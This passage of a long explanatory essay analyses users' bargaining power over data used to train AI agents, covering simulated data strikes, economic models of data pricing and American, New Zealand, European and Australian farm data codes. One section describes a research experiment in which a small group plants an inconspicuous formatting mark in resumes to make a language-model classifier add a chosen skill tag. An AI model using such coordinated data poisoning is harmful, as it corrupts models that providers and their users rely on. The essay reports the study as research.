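A group thirty times larger can claim only 17% more per member, but its total claim of $35 million is large enough to matter to a provider. Divided among 30 million people, that is about $1.17 each, so the group would do better to ask for a benefit that all its members share, such as a shorter retention period or a ban on training on private code. The provider should agree if the change would cost it less than the group's refusal. If members would each want more than $1.17 to accept training on their sessions, no price suits both sides, and it makes sense for the group to refuse.

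Scarcity changes the figures much more than size does. Suppose 10,000 people move obscure old databases to new systems, and their sessions add $5 million a year to the provider's business because nobody else's sessions teach the model this work. If 8,000 of them withdraw, the same formula gives a loss of 14.9%, or about $743,000, which is $93 a member. Each contributor now accounts for $500 of value on average instead of $10. The provider's alternatives still limit what the group can claim. If the provider could hire specialists to produce equivalent sessions for $200,000, the group could claim no more than $25 a member.

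### Simulated data strikes

A researcher can estimate the effect of a data strike without organizing one, by deleting users' data from a public dataset and retraining the model. Vincent, Hecht and Sen (2019) did this in *Data Strikes* with film ratings from MovieLens, a long-standing source of data for research on recommender systems. They used one dataset of a million ratings from 6,040 users and another of 20 million ratings.

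The researchers compared two kinds of protest. Strikers deleted their ratings but kept using the site as guests, so the system ranked films for them by average rating. Boycotters deleted their ratings and left. The researchers picked random groups ranging from 0.01% to 99% of users and retrained the recommender without their ratings, repeating this 250 times for each group size on the smaller dataset. They measured the damage using ratings they had kept out of training. If a user had given four stars or more to 20 of those films, the recommender chose its own top 20 for that user, and the score was the share of the liked films it found. Boycotters counted as zero, since the site no longer served them.

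With everyone's data, the recommender found 77.4% of the films users liked. A boycott by 30% of users cut this to 53.9%, while a strike by 30% cut it only to 76.7%. But a list with no personalisation already scores about 76%, because most people like popular films, so the strike removed about half the benefit of personalisation. A strike by 37.5% of users reduced the system's performance to that of an algorithm from 1999.

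A strike by 30% of users removed 37.0% of the benefit of personalisation on the larger dataset and 50.2% on the smaller one. Most of that loss fell on the strikers, because the system no longer had their data. Users who had not joined lost 25.4% of the benefit on the smaller dataset and 4.2% on the larger. On the larger dataset, 77% of users had to strike to hurt the others as much as a 30% strike did on the smaller one, probably because 20 million ratings contain the same patterns of taste many times over.

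Vincent and colleagues treated 30% as a realistic turnout because surveys in Europe and the United States found that 28% to 35% of consumers had at some time boycotted a product or bought one for political reasons. Doing this at least once takes much less commitment than joining a particular campaign, so 30% is probably closer to the maximum turnout than to a realistic one.

Some groups had more influence than their size would predict. When half of the horror fans went on strike, the other horror fans lost 0.24% of their hits, about seven times as much as everyone else. For users under 18 the ratio was nine, and for men, who supplied most of the ratings, it was close to one. A strike by half of the most active tenth of users did 1.84 times as much damage to non-strikers as a random strike that removed the same number of ratings. A strike by retired users did about half as much damage as expected.

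This is encouraging for specialists, but the effects are small and noisy. When half of the artists went on strike, recommendations for the other artists slightly improved. The link between a group's unusual taste and its power over similar users also depended on a few outliers. It was clear on a measure of correlation that outliers can sway, but not statistically significant on one that they can't.

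### Giving the data to a rival

Additional data has diminishing returns, so a data strike tends to do little harm to a provider that has plenty of similar data left, while giving the same data to a small competitor that starts with almost nothing can help it much more. *Can “Conscious Data Contribution” Help Users to Exert “Data Leverage” Against Technology Companies?* (Vincent and Hecht, 2021) simulated both tactics. Its "Large Co." held a full dataset, and its "Small Co." received the data of between 1% and 50% of users. The four tasks were predicting film ratings, recommending Pinterest images, sorting photographs into ten classes and detecting toxic comments. Small Co.'s score was the share of Large Co.'s improvement over a crude baseline that it could match.

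For Pinterest, data from 10% of users closed 80% of the gap between the rival and the large company. The other three tasks needed data from 20% of users to do the same. Data from 5% of users closed at least half the gap on every task. If the contributors also deleted their data from the large company, the gap narrowed by at most another five percentage points when 30% of users took part.

The invented curve from the worked example has the same asymmetry. A withdrawal by 30% of users costs the provider 3.5% of the data's value, but a rival with those users' data would have 88.7% of it. The measured curves also allow a check on the exponent of 0.1:

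- With 20% of the data, all four models achieved at least 80% of the possible improvement, and with 40% they achieved at least 90%. The formula gives 85% and 91%.
- With half the data, the results imply that the models kept about 91% of the improvement for toxic comments and 97% for Pinterest. The formula gives 93%.
- With 5% of the data, three of the four models achieved only 50% to 70%, where the formula gives 74%. With 1%, most did hardly better than guessing, where the formula gives 63%.

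So the formula is reasonable for groups of up to about 80% of users, but it understates the damage to the provider from larger groups. It also understates the damage on small datasets, as the 25.4% loss on the smaller MovieLens set shows. None of these curves comes from an AI agent. Vincent and Hecht chose models that were cheap to retrain and considered a language model the size of OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) too expensive to study this way. The nearest measurement for a coding tool is Tencent's Echo experiment, in which quality was still rising at 200,000 examples. That may mean the curve for code is steeper, or that 200,000 examples is still near the beginning.

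In the Nash model, a credible rival worsens the provider's outside option, because if talks fail, the provider loses data and a competitor gains it. Users don't have to quit to make this threat, since they can give copies of the same records to both companies. The threat works only if the rival can use the data. A small company can retrain a film recommender on a modest budget, but a company that wants to compete with a leading coding agent needs a strong base model and a great deal of computing power besides the session records.

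### Why people give data away cheaply

Users give their data away for free, even though it is worth a lot in total, partly because they are careless and the settings are tedious. Economists have also shown that giving it away can be rational, because one person's data reveals a lot about other people.

Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan (2020), in *The Economics of Social Data*, model a company that buys data from consumers one at a time and sells it to a producer, which uses it to charge each consumer a personalised price. Each consumer has to decide whether to accept the company's offer, knowing that the others will. Let $G_{\text{all}}$ be the share of the variation in a consumer's willingness to pay that everyone's data together can explain, and $G_{\text{others}}$ the share that everyone else's data can explain. The payment that persuades the consumer to sell is

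$$m = \tfrac{3}{8}\,(G_{\text{all}} - G_{\text{others}})$$

The producer pays up to $\tfrac{1}{4}G_{\text{all}}$ for the data about that consumer. Suppose the others' data explains 80% of the variation and the consumer's own data raises this to 81%. The company then pays the consumer 0.00375 in the model's units of money and can charge the producer 0.2025, 54 times as much. As the number of consumers grows, each one's data adds less, and the company's share approaches the whole value of the information.

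Consumers who negotiate as a group face a different choice from those who sell individually. In the extreme case where all consumers have the same tastes and know them perfectly, the others' data reveals everything about each consumer, so $G_{\text{all}}$ and $G_{\text{others}}$ both equal 1 and consumers who sell individually are paid nothing. But if nobody had sold, the producer could not have personalised its prices, and by Bergemann and colleagues' formulas each consumer would have been better off by $\tfrac{3}{8}$. The producer gains only $\tfrac{1}{4}$ per consumer, so a group that negotiated for everyone would ask for more than the producer would be willing to pay, and the sale wouldn't happen.

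*Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) reaches a similar result in a model of online platforms. Once other people have leaked a user's information, the user has less reason to protect it, so the price of data falls and people share too much. Under some conditions in the model, closing the data market would leave society better off. Competition between platforms doesn't raise the price enough and may make matters worse, which is a reason not to expect individual switching to solve the problem. The rival that Vincent and Hecht describe is a threat only because many users supply it with data together. *Too Much Data* proposes mediated data sharing as a remedy.

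With AI agents, the information at stake is mostly knowledge of how to do a job, and personalised prices matter less. If ten thousand accountants let an agent learn how to reconcile an awkward kind of ledger, one more accountant's refusal does not keep the method out of the next model. Other people's sharing can also help a user, as Bergemann and colleagues acknowledge. An accountant who opts out still gets the better agent. In either case, one person's choice makes little difference to what they receive, so few people have a reason to look for the data-sharing setting, and most keep the default.

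### Free-riding and the critical size of a group

The same logic weakens a group's refusal. If a campaign wins a shorter retention period, the provider will probably apply it to every account, including those of people who did nothing. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, adapt a classic model of this problem by the economist Mancur Olson. Let $\alpha$ be the share of the population in the group, $S(\alpha)$ the benefit of belonging to it, $c$ the cost of joining, and $\gamma$ the fraction of the benefit that outsiders enjoy anyway. A self-interested person joins only if

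$$S(\alpha) - c > \gamma S(\alpha), \quad\text{that is,}\quad S(\alpha) > \frac{c}{1-\gamma}$$

Suppose better terms are worth $1 a year to each user and joining the group takes 10 cents' worth of attention. If non-members get 95% of the benefit, joining gains a user only 5 cents, so they stay out. If non-members get half, joining gains 50 cents, so they join. A group can therefore recruit more easily with benefits it can limit to members, such as payments, discounts or legal help, than with improvements to the general terms.

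In this model, a group that passes the critical size sustains itself because everyone then wants to join. An organiser with money can subsidise early members until the group reaches that size. The worked example suggests that a data strike would rarely become self-sustaining. The benefit per member rises only from $1.00 to $1.17 as the group grows from 1% of users to 30%, so someone with no reason to join at 1% will usually still have none at 30%.

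As more users withhold their data, the provider can also profitably offer each of them more to return. In the example, when 30% of users are withholding, one member's return is worth $1.38 to the provider, while the member could gain only $1.17 by holding out. When 90% are withholding, the figures are $7.94 and $2.29. A provider could use targeted discounts or free usage to win members back without talking to the group.

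Some people will undercut the group without meaning to. The Data Leverage Newsletter's *Almost Everybody -- Including Both Data Creators and AI Companies -- Stands to Benefit* describes a writers' collective whose negotiations collapse because researchers release a large set of open textbooks on the same subjects and the price falls to zero. It calls this "accidental scabbing". The simulated developers that Li and colleagues built from public sessions could have a similar effect in coding.

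### Small groups that steer a model

Withdrawing data is a crude way for a group to use its size. Hardt and colleagues asked what a much smaller group could do by coordinating changes to the data its members contribute. They define the *critical mass* as the smallest share of the population that can reach a chosen level of success with some strategy.

"Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning" tests whether a simulated group of freelancers can influence a model by coordinating changes to their resumes. The experiment used 29,783 resumes from a platform for freelancers, and a small language model learned to tag each one with up to ten IT skills. The group tried to make the model add a particular skill tag to any resume with an inconspicuous formatting mark. In more than 2,000 training runs, the group succeeded with well under 0.5% of the training data, fewer than 125 resumes, if its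 members could change both their text and the skill labels attached to it.

If members could change only their text, the group needed about 10% of the resumes that already had the target skill, or between 1% and 5% of the whole dataset. The model then added the skill to its list but did not reliably put it first. Agent sessions are closer to this text-only case, because users write the messages but the provider assigns the labels. A group needed fewer members when the mark was rare in everyone else's data and when the rest of the data gave only weak evidence about the correct answer.

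Later work has made these results look more fragile:

- Karan (2025), in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives*, experimented with language-model classifiers and recommender systems, and found that a second group with its own goal could cut the first group's effect by as much as 75%.
- *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) extended the theory to several groups and found that the outcome depends on how large they are and how far their aims align.
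- *Sync or Sink* (2025) looked at members who carry out the plan imperfectly. An organiser may do better to coordinate a small group well than to recruit more people.
- *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) examined firms that train with differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any single record can affect the model. This makes collective action harder, since a group relies on exactly that influence.

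The last result means that a provider could protect its users' privacy and weaken their collective power with the same measure.

A more basic limit is that a group can influence one narrow response without much affecting what the model is worth. In the worked example, if 0.5% of users withdrew, the provider would lose about 0.05% of the data's value, so the same group that can redirect a resume tagger would have little bargaining power over money. The language models in Hardt and colleagues' and Karan's experiments also only classify text. An agent that writes code learns from far more data, through filters and rewards that the provider can adjust if it notices something odd.

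### What changes with AI agents

The film experiments overstate the power of a strike against an agent. Most of the damage on the larger dataset came from the strikers' own recommendations getting worse. An agent works mainly from the files and instructions it is given, and someone who opts out of training gets the same model as everyone else. The relevant figure is therefore the 4.2% loss to non-strikers, not the total of 37.0%. Coding companies also have substitutes for user data that recommender systems mostly lack.

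A group's bargaining power also depends on whether it can withdraw data that a company has already used. Vincent, Hecht and Sen assumed that strikers could erase their past ratings and that the company would retrain without them. An opt-out usually leaves existing models in service, though in 2021 the U.S. Federal Trade Commission made a company delete its customers' photos and the facial recognition models it had trained on them. A group of agent users would usually have to rely on withholding new sessions, which the Data Leverage Newsletter also recommends over trying to revoke data already used.

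An interruption would affect Cursor quickly because its training cycle lasts only five hours, but the effect might be small. If the cycle's length depends on how fast Cursor collects sessions, losing 30% of users at random would lengthen it to about seven hours, and training would continue.

There are also more ordinary sessions than training requires, as Tencent's small training set suggests. *Contesting Algorithmic Systems*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes a similar problem for ride-hailing drivers, who have little or no leverage when there are more of them than the work requires. Its suggested responses include dividing workers into segments and taking shifts. The finding about horror fans is the one most likely to carry over from films to agents. If specialists withheld their sessions, the model might do badly on their kind of work, which would give a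 competitor a chance to win those customers.

Users may also gain bargaining power because a model's value may not track its accuracy closely. Vincent, Hecht and Sen point out that the small gap between personalised and unpersonalised lists was worth about $1 billion to Netflix. If two coding agents are nearly equal, a slight loss of quality might move many customers from one to the other, and $p^{0.1}$ would then understate the damage from a strike.

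Users are also customers, and the boycott results show that this gives them much more bargaining power than their data does. A subscriber who pays $20 a month brings in $240 a year before the provider's costs, while losing one person's data costs the provider about $1 in the worked example. A group that could credibly threaten to move its subscriptions would have far more to bargain with than one that only changed a setting, though its members would also have to give up a tool they may depend on.

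The provider can also measure how much a group's data matters by retraining a model without that group's sessions, while the group has to guess. Vincent, Hecht and Sen worry that companies could use such simulations to prepare for strikes, or to identify the users whose interests they can safely ignore. The Data Leverage Newsletter suggests that universities or governments publish estimates of what data is worth, as the U.S. Department of Agriculture does with crop prices. It leaves open how large a data collective should be, since a small one lacks leverage and a very large one becomes unwieldy.

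## Farm data disputes and the voluntary codes that followed

In 2014, organisations representing American farmers began talks with the companies that collect farm data. These organisations had paid staff, dues-paying members and lobbyists, which users of AI agents don't have. They negotiated a voluntary code rather than call a data strike, and farm groups in New Zealand, Europe and Australia also chose voluntary codes. More than a decade later, it is possible to see how much the companies gave up.

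### What a tractor records and who profits

A connected John Deere machine generally takes between 50 and 200 measurements, some of them every second, according to John Deere's (2025) data statement for customers. These include the machine's position, speed, tilt, engine temperature and fuel consumption and, depending on the machine, readings such as the throughput and moisture of the crop. The machine sends them to Deere's online platform, the Operations Center, which also holds records of the task, the route, the products applied and the yield. Deere keeps the data in data centres around the world until the customer removes the machine or deletes the account.

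The farmer and anyone the farmer shares it with can view and export most of this data. Deere may also study the data to improve its products, use it to target marketing at the farmer, and combine an anonymised version with data from other farms. Its dealers can see a machine's data unless the farmer changes a setting for that machine. If a farmer finances a tractor through Deere, the loan documents may let the lender track the machine's location and condition, and turn the data feed back on after the farmer has turned it off.

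Deere does promise not to use material that farmers create themselves, such as notes, photographs and planting instructions, except to support those farmers or meet legal demands. An agent's session record contains much material that users create themselves, so an AI provider that made the same promise would have much less to train on.

Farmers are the first to benefit from their data. A yield map shows which parts of a field did badly and how a seed variety performed there that year. Larger benefits come from combining data from many farms, as Shannon Ferrell, an agricultural economist and lawyer at Oklahoma State University, explained to a committee of the US House of Representatives in 2015. In *Big Data and Agriculture*, Ferrell pointed out that a seed company with records from hundreds or thousands of farms can compare a variety across tens of thousands of combinations of soil, weather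 and management, and learn in a year or two what would take decades of field trials.

Farmers benefit from that knowledge too, through better advice, but the company holds the combined dataset and decides what to charge for it. In 2013 the seed company Monsanto paid $930 million for Climate Corp, which turned field data into advice and now belongs to Bayer. In September 2026 Deere introduced JD, an AI assistant that draws on customers' years of stored field and machine data (High Plains Journal, *Deere introduces JD, AI assistant that helps farmers*, 2026), so data that farmers uploaded for one purpose is now also used for another.

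### What farmers feared

In 2014 the American Farm Bureau Federation, a national farmers' organisation, noticed that many members were uneasy about the new data products. According to Janzen Ag Law's *What is Ag Data Transparent?*, they were asking whether the companies would use the data for their own purposes, whether a farmer could ever get it back, and whether to trust the companies at all. Todd Janzen, who runs that law firm, became the administrator of the certification scheme that followed, so his accounts are well informed, but he has a stake in the scheme.

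Two of the main worries were that the records would be resold and that companies selling seed or machinery would use them to sell the farmer more. A seller that knows how much extra grain its seed produces on a farm knows roughly the most that farmer would pay, and could set the kind of personalised price that Bergemann and colleagues modelled. Landlords and land buyers can also use yield records. A landlord could raise the rent on a field that a tenant's records show to be unusually productive. In Dairy Herd Management's *Who Really Owns Your Farm's Data?*, Bill Oemichen, who teaches law at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, describes hedge funds that use farm data to value land and then outbid farmers for it.

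Surveys found widespread unease:

- The Farm Bureau polled over 400 farmers in 2016. According to Sanderson, Wiseman and Poncini (2018), in *What’s behind the ag-data logo?*, 77% worried about who could access their data and 54% were unsure whether their contracts allowed sharing with third parties.
- A survey of 610 farmers in 2021 by Trust in Food, an initiative of the publisher Farm Journal, found that 73% did not trust private companies with their data and 58% did not trust government. Janzen (2023), in *Innovation in American Agriculture*, his testimony to a US Senate committee, adds that 69% feared that sharing would lead to more regulation.
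- In a poll of over 2,000 North American farmers, 65% did not know whether their contracts addressed the ownership and use of data, and another 9% said that they didn't, as Precision Farming Dealer, a trade magazine, reported.
- In an Australian survey published in 2017, 56% of producers had little or no trust in agribusiness to keep their data private. Almost half said that they had no understanding of the terms of data contracts before signing up to a new service, and a further 27% had little.

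People tend to say yes when asked whether they worry about who sees their data, and farm organisations and a farm publisher ran some of these surveys. The figures on contracts are more informative because they concern what farmers know. Three in four farmers could not say that their contract dealt with the most basic question about their data. They still kept buying the products, and Janzen told the Senate that many had embraced them.

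### Why owning the data settled little

The companies quickly conceded ownership. The 2014 principles, as reprinted in Precision Farming Dealer, state that "farmers own information generated on their farming operations". But American law does not recognise such information as property.

Owning a thing normally means being able to use it, sell it, destroy it and keep others away from it. That works for a tractor, which only one person can drive at a time. A yield record can sit on many computers at once, and none of the copies is any less useful for it. Ferrell went through the branches of intellectual property law to see which could give farmers something like ownership anyway:

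- Patents protect inventions, and a measurement isn't one.
- Copyright protects original works, and the US Supreme Court held in 1991, in *Feist Publications v. Rural Telephone Service*, that it does not extend to bare facts. The case concerned an alphabetical telephone directory. The number of bushels that came off a strip of land is a fact of the same kind. If someone writes a report that interprets the numbers and recommends a course of action, the report may get copyright, but its author is often the company.
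- Trade-secret law is the closest fit. It protects information that has economic value because others don't know it, provided that the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret.

Some farm records probably meet the first half of the trade-secret test, but the second half is harder to meet once a farmer has uploaded them to a platform whose terms let the company analyse and combine them. Ferrell called the fit arguable at best. Janzen concluded in Precision Farming Dealer, two years after the principles came out, that ownership is "an empty promise" unless the contract treats the data as a protected secret. Privacy law doesn't solve the problem, because it covers information about people, which a soil test or a record of engine torque usually isn't.

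The contract, which the company writes, therefore decides who controls the data. Sanderson and colleagues describe the usual farm data contract as a standard form offered on a take-it-or-leave-it basis, with links to further policies deep in the company's website. *Shared Yet Owned* (Berisha, Mooney and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 63 studies and still found no legal framework that explicitly gives farmers ownership of the non-personal data their machines generate. Academic debate has shifted from who owns the data to who may access it.

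Under the terms of Climate FieldView, Bayer's platform for field data, the farmer owns the farm data (clause 4.1), but the company owns anything it creates from that data (clause 4.2). The company also gets a licence to use, modify and build on the data for its own operations and research (clause 4.3). *Who owns farm data?* (Manitoba Co-operator, 2025) reported that when Oemichen asked farmers at a conference in Alberta in May 2025 who had read their agreements to the end, few raised a hand. He argued that the licence let Bayer combine their data and use it for machine learning. Bayer disputed his reading and replied that it does not sell individual farmers' data, does not use it to speculate on commodity markets and holds a certificate for transparency.

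Bayer's promises are compatible with Oemichen's main point, because a company can keep all of them and still earn money from what it learns. GitHub's terms for Copilot have the same structure. Developers have one advantage over farmers, which is that their code can be copyrighted. But much of what makes a session valuable for training, such as a developer's rejection of an edit, is a fact like a yield reading, and copyright doesn't protect facts.

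### The American principles and the seal

The principles came out of a series of round tables in 2014, where the Farm Bureau, the National Farmers Union and national associations of corn, soybean, wheat and sorghum growers met with the machinery makers Deere, CNH Industrial and AGCO, and with Monsanto and other seed and chemical companies. The text covered thirteen topics, among them ownership, notice, choice, portability and liability. More than 37 companies quickly pledged to uphold it, but "many failed to live up to that pledge", according to a 2024 history of the scheme in Precision Farming Dealer.

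Breaking the pledge cost nothing, because nobody was comparing it with the companies' contracts. To fix this, farm groups and companies launched a certification scheme in 2016, now called Ag Data Transparent. A company that wants its seal must answer a set of questions, originally ten. The current list, from Ag Data Transparent's *11 questions*, covers the following points:

1. who the company is, which product it wants to certify and who mainly uses it
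2. what categories of data it collects
3. whether its agreements address the ownership of user data
4. whether users can opt out of anonymised, aggregated datasets that other users can access
5. whether outside contractors must follow its data policies
6. whether it obtains consent before sharing data with third parties
7. whether signing up gives it the right to sell aggregated data without further consent
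8. whether it keeps an original copy of the data that the user can retrieve or have deleted
9. whether it will tell users about a security breach that exposes their data
10. whether it will tell users when its agreements change, and summarise the changes
11. whether its agreements cover what happens to the data if someone buys the company

Most of these questions ask only whether a contract addresses a subject, so a company whose terms claimed ownership of everything could truthfully answer yes to the third. None of them asks about payment or training AI models.

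The company sends Janzen's law firm its answers and the contracts behind them. It must also post the contracts online, where anyone can read them without logging in. The firm compares the answers with the contracts and emails a verdict of "approved" or "deficient". Approved answers go on the scheme's website within seven days, with links to the relevant clauses, and the company may put the seal on its marketing. The firm does not inspect what the company does with the data on its servers.

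A company that falls short can rewrite its contract, which is the scheme's aim. It can also keep the contract and change its answer from a mistaken "yes" to an accurate "no", or it can withdraw. A company that withdraws loses its fee and the use of a logo, but its customers never find out, because Ag Data Transparent's *Master Services Agreement* (2023) bars the scheme from revealing that the company ever applied. The agreement covers dealings between the scheme and the company, and gives farmers no remedy. The board can end a certified company's membership by majority vote if its conduct goes against the scheme's purpose.

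Failures are kept secret because a voluntary scheme that published them would get few applicants. Janzen also argues that no company submits its contracts unless it is willing to revise them. But the secrecy means that farmers can't distinguish a company that failed from one that never applied.

Companies fund the scheme through fees, which range from $2,500 for a small company to $7,500 for one with over $100 million in annual revenue. Renewal costs half as much, so even thirty of the largest companies renewing would bring in only $112,500 a year, which would pay for little auditing of computer systems. According to Ag Data Transparent, a majority of the farmer-led organisations on its board must approve all significant decisions, so farmers' representatives have a formal veto and the companies do not control the scheme.

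Membership grew slowly and was still in single digits when Deere joined in 2018, according to AgFunderNews' *John Deere Obtains Ag Data Transparent Certification*. Over 40 companies had earned the seal by November 2023. Desmond (2026), in *Ag Data Transparent*, reports that more than 50 had done so by July 2026, of which just over 30 were still active members. Some of the others have probably closed or merged, since the industry has consolidated. The active members include Deere's Operations Center and FieldView, so the seal covers a larger share of farmers than one would expect from the number of members.

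### One seal for opposite terms

Question 4, on opting out of aggregated data, bears most directly on bargaining, and certified companies give very different answers to it.

| Certified product | Can a farmer stay out of aggregated data? |
|---|---|
| FARMserver (Beck's Hybrids) | Yes. The company aggregates nothing unless the farmer expressly agrees |
| Climate FieldView (Bayer) | No. Farmers can keep data off Bayer's servers, but may lose some features |
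| Cropwise (Syngenta) | No. Other users cannot see the aggregated data |
| Agi3 (a risk-management platform) | "Yes", but the clause cited lets the company use aggregated data for any lawful purpose |

All of these earned the same seal. According to Precision Farming Dealer, the question has no right or wrong answer because what matters is that users know their options. Desmond reports that Janzen described the same principle, that certification requires openness and doesn't restrict what a company may do.

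The Agi3 entry suggests that the checking can be loose even by that standard. The clause in Ag Data Transparent's *Agi3 Ltd* describes how the company creates aggregated data and offers no way to opt out. In answer to question 7, the company denies that signing up lets it sell aggregated data without further consent, and cites a clause that limits the use of the farmer's own data to the project. But aggregated data falls under the first clause, which permits any lawful purpose, so the short answers make the contract look better for farmers than it is.

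Consent can also be interpreted broadly. Syngenta answers yes when asked whether it obtains consent before sharing data with third parties. Ag Data Transparent's *Syngenta* shows that anyone who accepts the terms and the privacy notice has consented to all the sharing described in them. The answer is accurate, but it leaves a farmer who clicked "accept" without reading no better off than before.

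### The revision and the model contract

In 2024 the scheme's members rewrote the principles. They told companies to put all their data terms into a single, simple agreement where possible, to name the kinds of partner that may receive the data, and to explain whether they will use it to train AI models. A company that is sold should notify farmers and let them delete their data. The wording on ownership became weaker, or perhaps more accurate, changing from a belief that farmers own the information in the 2014 text to a belief that they "should own" it (Ag Data Transparent, 2024). Adopting the principles is "not mandatory", even for members.

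The scheme also offers a model contract that companies can download and use. AgWeb's *Closing the Transparency Gap* reports hundreds of downloads of the first version over five years. The current version dates from November 2025, and it shows what a body with a farmers' veto considers reasonable terms. No-Till Farmer's *Updating the Model Ag Data Use Agreement* describes the main provisions:

- The farmer owns the original farm data, and can delete it while the account is active or within 30 days of leaving.
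- The company owns the *usage data*, such as when and how often the farmer uses the service.
- The company also owns the *derived data*, meaning anything it creates or infers from farm data that does not include the original records.
- The company may combine the farmer's data with other farms' data and train AI models on it, provided that the results don't disclose the farmer's data outside the company.
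- The company may not sublicense the farmer's data without consent.

This contract is unusually clear, but it gives the company the predictions, the combined datasets and the trained models, which are nearly everything that makes the data valuable at scale. The farmer keeps the raw records, which are worth little to anyone else on their own. A company might well have drafted the same terms without any round table.

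### Codes in New Zealand, Europe and Australia

New Zealand's Farm Data Code also dates from 2014 and was first funded by dairy farmers and a government ministry. It requires companies to disclose what rights they claim in the data and what rights the farmer has, but does not prescribe either. According to Sanderson and colleagues, a company audits itself against a checklist and makes a statutory declaration that it complies, which is a formal statement with legal consequences if it is false. A review panel then assesses the evidence and makes a recommendation to the independent company that owns the code. Accreditation lasts a year and lets the company display a trade mark. The declaration gives New Zealand's code a little more force than the American questionnaire, but the code is still about disclosure.

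The EU code of conduct, published in April 2018, sets a higher standard for companies on paper. It calls the farmer the *data originator*, a term that avoids the legal problem with ownership. Companies should collect and use the data only with the originator's explicit and informed permission, given through a contract. *EU launches code of conduct on use of farm data*, in the Irish Farmers Journal, reported that the originator may also share in the benefits, and may give the data to several parties unless a contract provides otherwise. Since companies write the contracts, they could often use that exception to prevent such sharing.

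The code's signatories are associations, including Copa-Cogeca for farmers and cooperatives and CLIMMAR for machinery dealers. Agence Europe's *Two new partners sigh up to EU Code of Conduct* reported more than ten signatories a year after the code was published. An association's signature doesn't bind its individual members. The code has no certifier and no seal, and its text describes compliance as voluntary.

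Australia's voluntary code came later. The National Farmers' Federation asked the government for at least A$250,000 to set it up, formed a working group in March 2018 and published the code in 2020. While it was being drafted, Sanderson and colleagues warned agricultural industries in general against adopting such codes hastily or without scrutiny. They argued that codes need credible monitoring and a better measure of success than the number of companies that join.

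### Whether terms or trust changed

In 2016, the year certification began, 77% of US farmers surveyed worried about access to their data. In 2021, 73% of those surveyed distrusted private companies with their data. The two surveys asked different people different questions, so they can't show whether trust rose or fell. A fair test of certification would compare farmers who use certified products with similar farmers who don't, or compare companies' contracts from before and after certification. Neither comparison appears in this literature.

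Ryan, Atik and colleagues (2024), in *The future of agricultural data-sharing policy in Europe*, noted that six years after the EU code came out, little was still known there also about how the industry had received it or how far companies had implemented it. Atik and Martens (2021), in *Competition Problems and Governance of Non-personal Agricultural Machine Data*, compared the American and European codes and identified a problem that neither was designed to solve. Farm data is locked into particular machines and devices, which reduces competition among the companies that sell services based on it, and better disclosure doesn't make it easier for farmers to switch providers.

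The best evidence that terms improved comes from the scheme's administrator, Janzen, who told the Senate that the project had pushed more companies to write data policies, including some that never applied for the seal. That is plausible, since a company with no policy could easily copy the model contract. But the 2024 principles, issued ten years after the companies signed, added a section on simple contracts because technology contracts "have largely not lived up to" the ideal of simplicity, as Janzen wrote in Strip-Till Farmer's *New Concepts in the Updated Core Principles for Ag Data* (2024).

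Defenders of the codes can still point to two benefits that farmers did not have in 2013. A farmer can read eleven short answers from Bayer and from Beck's side by side, each with a link to the clause behind it, in much less time than it would take to read the contracts. Certified companies also sort farm data into the same named categories, such as machine, land, agronomic and financial data. Ag Data Transparent's *Question 2* explains that a farmer may be happy to send machine data to the manufacturer but unwilling to send financial records, and cannot make that distinction in a contract that calls everything "data".

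The codes may also prepare the way for law, because a decade of certified answers gives legislators the definitions they need and some idea of what companies will accept. Sanderson and colleagues see codes as a complement to statute, filling gaps that legislators are slow to reach. Nebraska's Agricultural Data Privacy Act gives companies until 1 January 2027 to update their contracts, and one company already applies the act's protections in all fifty states, according to AgriNews' *Nofence extends Nebraska’s farm data protections to producers nationwide* (2026).

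Critics mainly object that knowing the terms doesn't help a farmer who can't refuse them. Oemichen thinks that most farms lack the size or legal support to negotiate with the large companies, and that only the biggest might get them to listen. In the bargaining model, disclosure doesn't change the company's outside option, because the company loses no data when a farmer understands the contract better. Disclosure can improve the farmer's outside option only if a comparable product with better terms exists and switching to it is cheap. Switching usually isn't cheap for a farmer who owns several hundred thousand dollars' worth of one manufacturer's machinery.

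The critics are right about the large platforms, but the codes deserve more credit where farmers have a real choice. A farmer who only wants to store field maps can choose between Beck's and Bayer. Ag Data Transparent's *Question 4* quotes Beck's saying that farmers should understand aggregation before they sign up. That is a selling point only if buyers can see that competitors do it differently.

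The codes also left it to individual farmers to penalise companies for bad terms. Janzen advises farmers to ask an uncertified company why it has no seal, and Oemichen tells them to read their contracts and look for one. This advice is sensible, but it means the scheme depends on each farmer acting alone, although the farm organisations that built it had acted as a group to get the companies to negotiate in 2014. Oemichen puts more hope in cooperatives that farmers own.

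### Three of the questions, rewritten for a session record

AI providers already publish most of the information a seal like this would require, but it is spread across help pages and terms of service. Three of the farm questions show what a common questionnaire would add.

**What categories of data does the platform collect?** For an agent, the question could be "Which of these can the provider receive, and which may it train on: prompts, the contents of files the agent opens, commands and their output, approvals and corrections, and finished work?"

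An honest provider would say that it receives nearly all of them. Its answers about training would be more useful. Many users probably don't realise that a file the agent opened on its own may count as their input, and learning this might lead them to keep some folders out of the agent's reach. A group could also use the named categories to ask for specific terms, such as allowing training on corrections but not on the contents of private files. The answers alone would not oblige a provider to offer such terms.

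**Can users opt out of aggregated datasets?** The farm version of this question leaves out the default, so a company that aggregates data only with permission and one that aggregates everything until the farmer objects could both answer yes. A version for agents should include it: "Does the provider train on session records by default, can the user refuse, and what stops working if they refuse?"

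If GitHub answered honestly, it would say that it trains on individual Copilot subscribers' data by default but that they can refuse without losing anything. Google would have to say that Gemini Spark users can refuse only by giving up the agent. OpenAI would have to say that a thumbs-up can release a whole conversation for training even after the user has opted out. Publishing these answers side by side would help people choose a product and would embarrass the provider with the worst answer. But under the American scheme's rules, Google could give its answer and still receive the seal.

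**Can users retrieve or delete their data?** For AI agents, this question should cover whether users can get a copy of each session record, have the provider delete it, and also have its influence removed from models already trained.

Claude Code already leaves its users a copy of their sessions, and the large providers allow deletion with some exceptions, but deletion does not extend to models already trained on the data. The farm company Agi3 has kept its seal with certified terms stating that machine learning models made from a farmer's data before the farmer withdraws consent cannot be deleted. A similar disclosure for agents would not recover anyone's past sessions, but it might persuade some users to choose their settings before their first session instead of after a bad experience. With a training cycle as short as Cursor's five hours, a developer who has second thoughts the next morning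 may already be too late.

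## Laws that give producers ownership of or access to their data

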